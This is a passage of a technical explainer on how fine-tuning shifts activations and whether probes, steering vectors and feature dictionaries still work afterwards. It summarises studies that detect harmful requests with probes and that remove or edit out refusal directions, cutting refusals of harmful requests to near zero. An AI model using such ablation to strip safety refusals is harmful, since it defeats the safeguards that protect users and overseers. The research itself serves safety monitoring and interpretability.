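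As a control, Liao and colleagues kept the same number of randomly chosen weight changes in each layer as there were value-output weights. On the charts, these random changes recovered about 56% of the improvement in loss, compared with 75% for the value-output weights. The value-output weights did better on every task, but much of the improvement they recovered didn't depend on choosing that group.

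A transplanted group may also fail because it receives inputs that it never received in training, whether the group is tuned weights in the old model or restored weights in the tuned model. When Shao and Wu copied only the MLP weights of a reasoning model into its base model, the output became repetitive nonsense, but this doesn't show that those weights were irrelevant to reasoning. Swapping attention patterns avoids mismatched weights, but it also carries over changes that began in earlier layers.

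Testing combinations of groups can separate interactions from individual effects. Four groups give only 16 combinations of old and tuned weights, and each needs one run over the test text. Measuring each combination's loss on ordinary text would show which ones no longer work properly.

### A test for gains after reinforcement learning

In the CLIP experiments, keeping only the LayerNorm changes recovered none of the accuracy. The gains probably moved very little, as in the biography model. Training on the charts took about 325 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, which would let an optimizer such as Adam move a gain by only about 0.003. Both results are therefore weak evidence about the effects of larger gain changes, and neither comes from reinforcement learning.

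To test a model tuned with RLVR, researchers would need the 32-bit master copies from before and after training, because the bf16 gains may be identical. They would restore all the gains to their original values, feed recorded text to the model and measure the drift at every layer, separating the common shift from the input-specific drift. They would then put the tuned gains into the original model and measure again. For the gain before the output matrix, they would need to check the predictions separately, since changing that gain causes no drift in the residual stream.

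Restoring only the gains could create new drift if their changes had offset changes in the next matrices. Researchers could check for this by multiplying the gains into those matrices and comparing the results with those from the original model.

If the gains turned out to cause little drift, researchers could investigate why by multiplying the gain changes by 10 and by 100 and applying them to the original model. If the drift then became substantial, that would mean that gains can matter but had barely moved. Researchers could also randomize the signs of the gain changes and compare the resulting drift, to test whether training had aligned the changes with directions that the model uses.

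By a rough estimate, gain changes in a short run should cause very little drift. In the earlier 400-step example, each gain changes by at most about 0.04%. Suppose this changes each sublayer's output by 0.1%, and each output is a tenth as long as the residual stream. In a 32-layer model, the errors from all 64 sublayers would add up to a drift of about 0.6%, even if they all pointed in the same direction. A much larger drift would mean that later layers had amplified the errors or that some sublayers were unusually sensitive to their gains.

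## What drift does to probes, steering vectors and feature dictionaries

Researchers often build a probe or steering vector on one checkpoint and want to reuse it after fine-tuning. Whether it still works depends less on the size of the drift than on how the drift differs between the inputs it was built to separate. Drift that shifts the activations for all inputs equally leaves concept directions unchanged, but it can push a probe's scores across a fixed threshold.

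### Thresholds and directions

Take a concept direction v = μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations on inputs with and without the concept. If the two groups drift by δ₁ and δ₀ on average, the direction in the fine-tuned model is

v′ = v + δ₁ − δ₀

When both groups drift by the same δ, the two terms cancel and v′ = v. The same drift can still affect a fixed probe, because it changes every score w · x by w · δ but leaves the threshold unchanged.

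Suppose four inputs with the concept have activations (4, 1), (4, −1), (6, 1) and (6, −1), and four without it have (0, 1), (0, −1), (2, 1) and (2, −1). The concept direction is (4, 0). A probe with a threshold of 3 on the first coordinate classifies all eight correctly. The table shows how three kinds of drift affect the probe.

| Drift with the concept | Drift without it | New direction | Accuracy, old threshold | Accuracy, best new threshold | Accuracy, new probe |
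|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−2.5, 1) | (−2.5, 1) | (4, 0) | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| (−2, 2) | (2, −2) | (0, 4) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| (0, 2) | (0, −2) | (4, 4) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The common shift of (−2.5, 1) lowers every score by 2.5, so two of the inputs with the concept fall below the threshold of 3. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 restores all the original classifications.

Drifts of (−2, 2) for one group and (2, −2) for the other are about as long, but they average to zero and turn the direction that separates the groups by 90 degrees. The old probe now gives both groups the scores 2, 2, 4 and 4, so no threshold on those scores can separate them, but a new probe that reads the second coordinate can.

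If one group drifts by (0, 2) and the other by (0, −2), the direction turns by 45 degrees, but the old probe is unaffected because it ignores the second coordinate. The angle between the old and new directions therefore doesn't determine whether a probe still works. If the groups drifted towards each other until they overlapped, even a new linear probe would fail.

The AUC, a common measure of probe performance, doesn't depend on the probe's threshold, so it can't show when drift has made that threshold wrong. It is the chance that a random input with the concept scores higher than a random input without it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 1 for inputs with the concept and −1 for inputs without it. With a threshold of 0, the AUC is 0.92 and the accuracy is 84%. If every score then falls by 1,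 the AUC stays at 0.92, but the probe misses half of the inputs with the concept instead of 16%.

In a model of width 4,096, a shift in a random direction typically has only 1/64 of its length along a probe's weight vector w, so even a large drift may hardly change the probe's scores. But the shifts from fine-tuning aren't random, and they may move activations along the direction of the concept that the probe measures.

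### Probes reused after distillation and instruction tuning

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two models fine-tuned from each: a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and the developer's instruction-tuned model. The training data came from XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which harmless requests use alarming words, such as asking how to kill a Python process.

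Each cell in the last two columns gives the change in AUC, followed by the rotation of the direction from safe to unsafe prompts.

| Base model (typical layer) | AUC on base model | Distilled model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (18) | 0.878 | −0.003, 34.9° | −0.006, 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B (17) | 0.908 | −0.011, 35.1° | +0.017, 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B (40) | 0.899 | +0.003, 31.2° | +0.027, 17.4° |
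| Qwen2.5-32B (43) | 0.931 | +0.010, 30.5° | +0.006, 17.1° |

The uncertainty on these changes is up to 0.04, so small losses remain possible. On 1,974 prompts from another benchmark, not used to train the probes, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

A simple model explains why a rotation of 30 degrees costs so little. If the two groups form round clouds with the same spread σ, and their centres are d′σ apart, a probe along the line between the centres has

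AUC = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A probe at an angle θ to that line sees the gap shrink by a factor of cos θ while the spread stays the same. In the distilled 14B model, a newly trained probe had an AUC of 0.923, which corresponds to d′ = 2.02. Rotating it by 31.2 degrees would leave 86% of that gap and an AUC of 0.889. The old probe did slightly better than this, with 0.903.

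The old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation in the four distilled models, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles. Tsatsos suggests that some of the rotation lies in directions that don't affect the probes' output, as in the 45-degree example. The instruction-tuned models showed no consistent difference from the prediction. Distillation rotated directions for properties unrelated to safety, such as prompt length, by comparable amounts, so the effect was not specific to harmfulness.

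The probes' thresholds held up less well than their AUC, which barely changed between the base and distilled models. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign but harmful-sounding prompts in the base models and 38% to 68% in the distilled models. Because the AUC was stable, the scores of harmful prompts probably rose too, as they would if all scores shifted together.

Changing the prompts can worsen a threshold's performance even more than changing the model. Even without fine-tuning, a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in the other benchmark.

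A probe that mainly detects alarming vocabulary would also transfer easily, because both models receive the same words. On XSTest, the base models' probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC. On the other benchmark, the margin was 0.03 to 0.20, so some of the successful transfer may come from little more than word detection.

Probes for truthfulness transferred well too. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on two models fine-tuned from it, the Tulu 3 SFT checkpoint and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On six sets of true and false statements, the base model's probe had an accuracy between 2.3 points below and 3.8 points above that of a probe trained on the fine-tuned model. Accuracy depends on a probe's threshold as well as its direction, so both must have still worked after fine-tuning.

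*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) transferred probes between less closely related models using only unlabelled, neutral text. Closer alignment between two models' representations did not mean better probe transfer there either. Mean-shift probes, which have no settings to tune, matched or beat tuned logistic regression.

### Why steering can fail when a probe still works

A probe depends on the activations at one layer, while a steering vector also depends on what later layers do with them. Let y be some later quantity, such as the score of a word that begins a refusal. Adding αv to the residual stream changes y by approximately

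α ∇y · v

where ∇y is the gradient of y with respect to the stream at that layer. If fine-tuning changes only later layers, the probe's readings stay the same, but ∇y changes, so the steering effect can grow, vanish or change sign.

Changes to normalization gains can alter how strongly a steering vector affects each layer. If the vector lies mostly on coordinates whose gains have halved in the next layer, that layer receives about half of the intended push. Doubling the vector would compensate there, but layers with unchanged gains would then receive twice the intended push.

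Changes to the query weights can also stop a steering vector from working. Suppose the vector works by making a head attend to a harmful word, whose key is (3, 0), rather than to the only other token, whose key is (0, 0). Before fine-tuning, the vector changes the head's query from (0, 0) to (1, 0), which raises the harmful word's share of attention from 50% to 95% (leaving out the division by √k). If fine-tuning changes W_Q so that the same vector changes the query to (0, 1) instead, the share stays at 50%.

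Drift at the vector's own layer can also weaken it, if the drift lengthens the residual stream and normalization then scales everything down.

In the models that Du and colleagues tested, the base model's vectors for steering towards "true" or "false" still worked after fine-tuning. On a scale where 1 means a complete reversal of the model's answer, they scored within 0.04 of the fine-tuned models' own vectors on all six datasets.

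Refusal did not transfer in the same way. The researchers computed the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests in each model, then used each difference vector to steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Adding the vector should make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing its direction at every layer should stop the model from refusing harmful ones.

| Source of the direction | Harmless requests refused after adding it | Harmful requests refused after removing it |
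|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100% | 1% |
| Tulu 3 SFT | 98% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 8% | 95% |

The base model's direction worked better in the SFT model, where adding it raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 85%. Removing it from the SFT model had no effect on refusals of harmful requests, but even removing the SFT model's own direction lowered those refusals only from 99% to 79%.

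In Tsatsos's experiments on the same base and instruction-tuned Llama models, a harmfulness probe transferred without loss. The two results are compatible. The base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, so its difference vector may mostly represent the topic of a request. Such a vector can help detect harmful requests without causing refusals. The studies also used different prompts, token positions and layers, so comparing them can't show whether changed weights in later layers caused the difference in results.

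The training method may also matter. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compared refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B after several kinds of fine-tuning. Tsatsos cites its finding that some methods produce a distinct refusal mechanism.

After fine-tuning, steering can also affect the wrong behaviour. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* tested steering meant to reduce social bias. In pretrained models, steering suppressed stereotypical outputs as intended, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs. A test that counts only stereotypical outputs could miss this failure.

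### Steering built into the weights

Developers can also make a steering effect permanent by editing the weights. To weaken a behaviour with direction d, which has length 1, they change every matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

W′ = W − a d dᵀW

With a = 1, the matrix can no longer write anything along d. Changing the minus sign to a plus amplifies the behaviour instead.

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, made such edits to five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One edit suppressed refusal and the other shortened answers. They then trained all the weights further, using SFT on general instructions or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a learned reward model scores the answers. The table gives averages over the five models.

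| Measure | Original | After the edit | Edit, then SFT | Edit, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Tokens in a "brief" answer | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

By the researchers' measure, SFT undid an average of 69% of the edit's effect on refusal across the models. About 0.1% of the SFT examples were refusals, so a small amount of contrary data may have been enough. Refusal rates on harmful requests ranged from 45% in Llama-3-8B to 86% in Qwen3-14B. Glass and colleagues warn against using the table to compare SFT with RLHF, because the two runs used different data and settings.

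The edit itself remained almost intact. The researchers measured how much of the original weight along d had returned:

ρ = (‖dᵀW_tuned‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖) / (‖dᵀW_original‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖)

After fine-tuning (SFT) on the models with suppressed refusal, ρ averaged 1.0% and stayed below 2% in every run. Fine-tuning changed the weights along d more than along random directions, but the change was almost perpendicular to the pattern that the edit had removed. The researchers conclude that refusal returned through other pathways.

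That conclusion needs a measurement of activations, because ρ compares the sizes of weights, not what they write. In a matrix with 4,096 inputs, an update 1% as large as the original weights and perfectly aligned with an input could write 64% as much along d as the original weights would if they were randomly oriented. The original weights were presumably better aligned than random, so the true share would be lower. Measuring the component along d on harmful prompts, and removing it again, would show whether the direction still controls refusal, but Glass and colleagues did not try removing it again.

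### Feature dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a feature dictionary that represents each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from thousands. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognizable concept. Many SAEs activate a feature only when its score exceeds a learned threshold, so a shift common to all activations can switch many features on or off, just as it can flip a probe's output.

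*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) compared activations with SAE features before and after fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B, a 26-layer instruction-tuned model. The SAE had 262,144 features and stayed fixed. The table shows cosine similarities after training on 2,000 examples of MultiNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another.

| Layer | Raw activations | SAE features |
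|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.996 | 0.874 |
| 13 | 0.992 | 0.830 |
| 22 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

A cosine of 0.960 corresponds to an angle of 16 degrees, and to a drift of 28% if the activation's length stays the same. Chopra infers that what the model represents changes extensively even though the activations are nearly stable, but a drift of this size is not especially small.

Raw cosines can also be high because activations share a large average component. If 90% of an activation's squared length is the same for every text and doesn't change, then when the overall cosine is 0.96, the rest has a cosine of only 0.6. The SAE subtracts a fixed vector before it computes its features, which can remove much of the shared component. That subtraction could explain much of the gap between the two columns without any special change to the features.

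Chopra also subtracted the average drift and looked for the main directions in the remaining, input-specific drift. Across four training tasks, a single direction accounted for 68% to 89% of this drift at layer 7, but no direction the analysis identified at layer 22 accounted for more than 33%. Correcting one direction would therefore remove a much smaller share of it at layer 22.

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs trained on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The share of variance that the SAEs failed to reconstruct rose by about 5% when the base models processed chat text instead of ordinary text. It rose by another 2% to 3% when the chat versions of those models processed the same text. The change of text therefore hurt reconstruction more than the change of weights did.

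A dictionary can reconstruct the chat model's activations well even when the active features differ from the base model's. For 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer, the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. On these tokens, the features active in both models made up 10% to 50% of those active in either. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning reuses existing features in new situations.

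To test the idea on refusal, they used an SAE for layer 15 of the Gemma-2-2B base model. They picked the 64 features whose activity rose most on harmful requests in the chat model, and combined them to approximate the chat model's refusal direction. The combination had a cosine of 0.51 with that direction, but removing the combined direction cut safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. When they picked 64 features by the base model's activity instead, safe responses fell only to about 70%, and the two sets shared just 5 features.

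This shows that a dictionary from before fine-tuning can describe a mechanism that fine-tuning strengthened. The weight changes may not have caused the whole difference between the two sets of features, because the format also changed. The researchers recorded the chat model's activations at the end of its chat template and the base model's at a line break.

Dictionaries don't always transfer this well. Tsatsos cites an earlier test in which a base model's SAE worked almost as well as a new one on the Mistral-7B chat model but reconstructed activations poorly on the first-generation Gemma 2B chat model.

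Researchers can sometimes update a dictionary by shifting its concepts. In *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*, Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues (2025) did this for models that process both images and text. They reconstructed many of the fine-tuned model's concepts by adding a shift vector to each original concept, although other concepts appeared or disappeared. One correction to the activations is enough if all the concepts need the same shift, but if they need different shifts, the directions between them have changed too.

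### Reinforcement learning compared with supervised fine-tuning

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, compared SFT and RLVR on the same maths and programming tasks. They used four instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. For seven concepts, including refusal, sycophancy and power-seeking, they chose the layer that best separated examples with and without the concept. They then measured

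separation ratio = ‖μ₁′ − μ₀′‖ / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

SFT moved the two averages closer together for several concepts, including refusal and power-seeking, while RLVR left the distances largely unchanged. Scores on 15 alignment measures also changed more after SFT, by an average of 5.0 percentage points compared with 1.5 after RLVR. Across the trained checkpoints, the absolute correlation between the change in distance and the change in behaviour ranged from 0.57 to 0.95, depending on the concept.

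The comparison doesn't isolate the training method. SFT could have moved each weight two to five times as far as RLVR did, by a rough calculation from the learning rates and numbers of steps. RLVR also penalized predictions that differed from the original model's. Adding a similar penalty to SFT reduced the changes in behaviour and partly restored the distances, so some of RLVR's apparent advantage may come from the penalty.

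A separation ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee that an old probe still works. In the two-dimensional example, the direction turned from (4, 0) to (0, 4) with a ratio of exactly 1, and the old probe's accuracy fell to chance. A ratio below 1 can be harmless if the spread within each group shrinks by the same factor. Elcock and colleagues did not test whether old probes or steering vectors transferred.

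Tsatsos applied old probes to four models trained only with reinforcement learning. The AUC changed by at most 0.002, but the relative drift was only 0.6% to 1.8%. In the same preliminary run, the distilled models' activations had cosine similarities of 0.79 to 0.96 with those of the original models, compared with at least 0.9998 for the reinforcement-learning models. He left the reinforcement-learning models out of the main study because they had changed too little to test whether a probe still works after a model changes.

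Reinforcement learning can also cause enough drift to make a probe's threshold unreliable. In the Qwen3-8B experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the average direct-mode activation moved just over halfway along the reasoning direction, so a probe with its threshold halfway between the two modes would now classify that average as reasoning.

That answer might be correct, since the model may really be doing more of its reasoning in direct mode. If so, refitting the threshold to the old labels would hide that change.

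No published study appears to link probe or steering transfer to the number of weights changed. Tsatsos notes that the small drift in his reinforcement-learning models agrees with the sparse updates that Mukherjee and colleagues found, but he did not count changed weights. A direct test could compare probe accuracy after an update and after a random-sign copy of it, like those Shiromani used. Both change the same weights, so the number changed couldn't explain any difference in accuracy.

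### Checking a probe or vector after fine-tuning

The following checks start with the cheapest and separate a moved threshold from a moved direction or a lost causal effect.

1. **Compare activations on fixed inputs.** Run both checkpoints on the same tokens, in the format the tool will face in use. Measure the average change in the probe's score separately for each class, relative to the spread of scores within the class. Raw cosines are a poor substitute, because a few very large coordinates can dominate them. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the raw cosine between the base and distilled safety directions ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts Tsatsos held out.

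2. **Subtract the mean shift.** This needs no labels. For a linear probe, subtracting δ from every activation is the same as raising the threshold by w · δ. The inputs should resemble those the probe will face, since different kinds of text may have different average shifts. The shift itself is worth examining before discarding it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that after fine-tuning on a narrow subject, activation differences on the first few tokens of random text could reveal that subject.

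3. **Refit the threshold.** Keep the old direction and choose a new threshold on labelled examples, then test it on others. If accuracy recovers, the old direction is still usable. If the AUC has fallen, no threshold will fully restore the probe. Including harmless inputs that resemble harmful ones makes it easier to notice a rise in false alarms.

4. **Compare refitted directions.** Train a new probe on the fine-tuned model. If it clearly beats the old one, the useful direction has moved. If both do badly, the model may no longer represent the concept in a linear way at that layer. To interpret the angle between directions, put both models' activations on the same scale and measure how much the direction varies between two halves of the data from a single model. Differences of means are more suitable for this than logistic regression weights, which can differ between training runs even when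 the underlying directions agree.

5. **Test the causal effect.** Steer the fine-tuned model with the old vector, the refitted vector and a random vector of the same length, and measure unrelated behaviours as well as the intended one. If only the refitted vector works, the direction has moved. If neither works, later layers may respond to it differently, or the behaviour may depend on something else. Trying several strengths helps to rule out a vector that is merely too short. For steering built into the weights, the test has to measure behaviour, because the edit can remain after its effect has gone.
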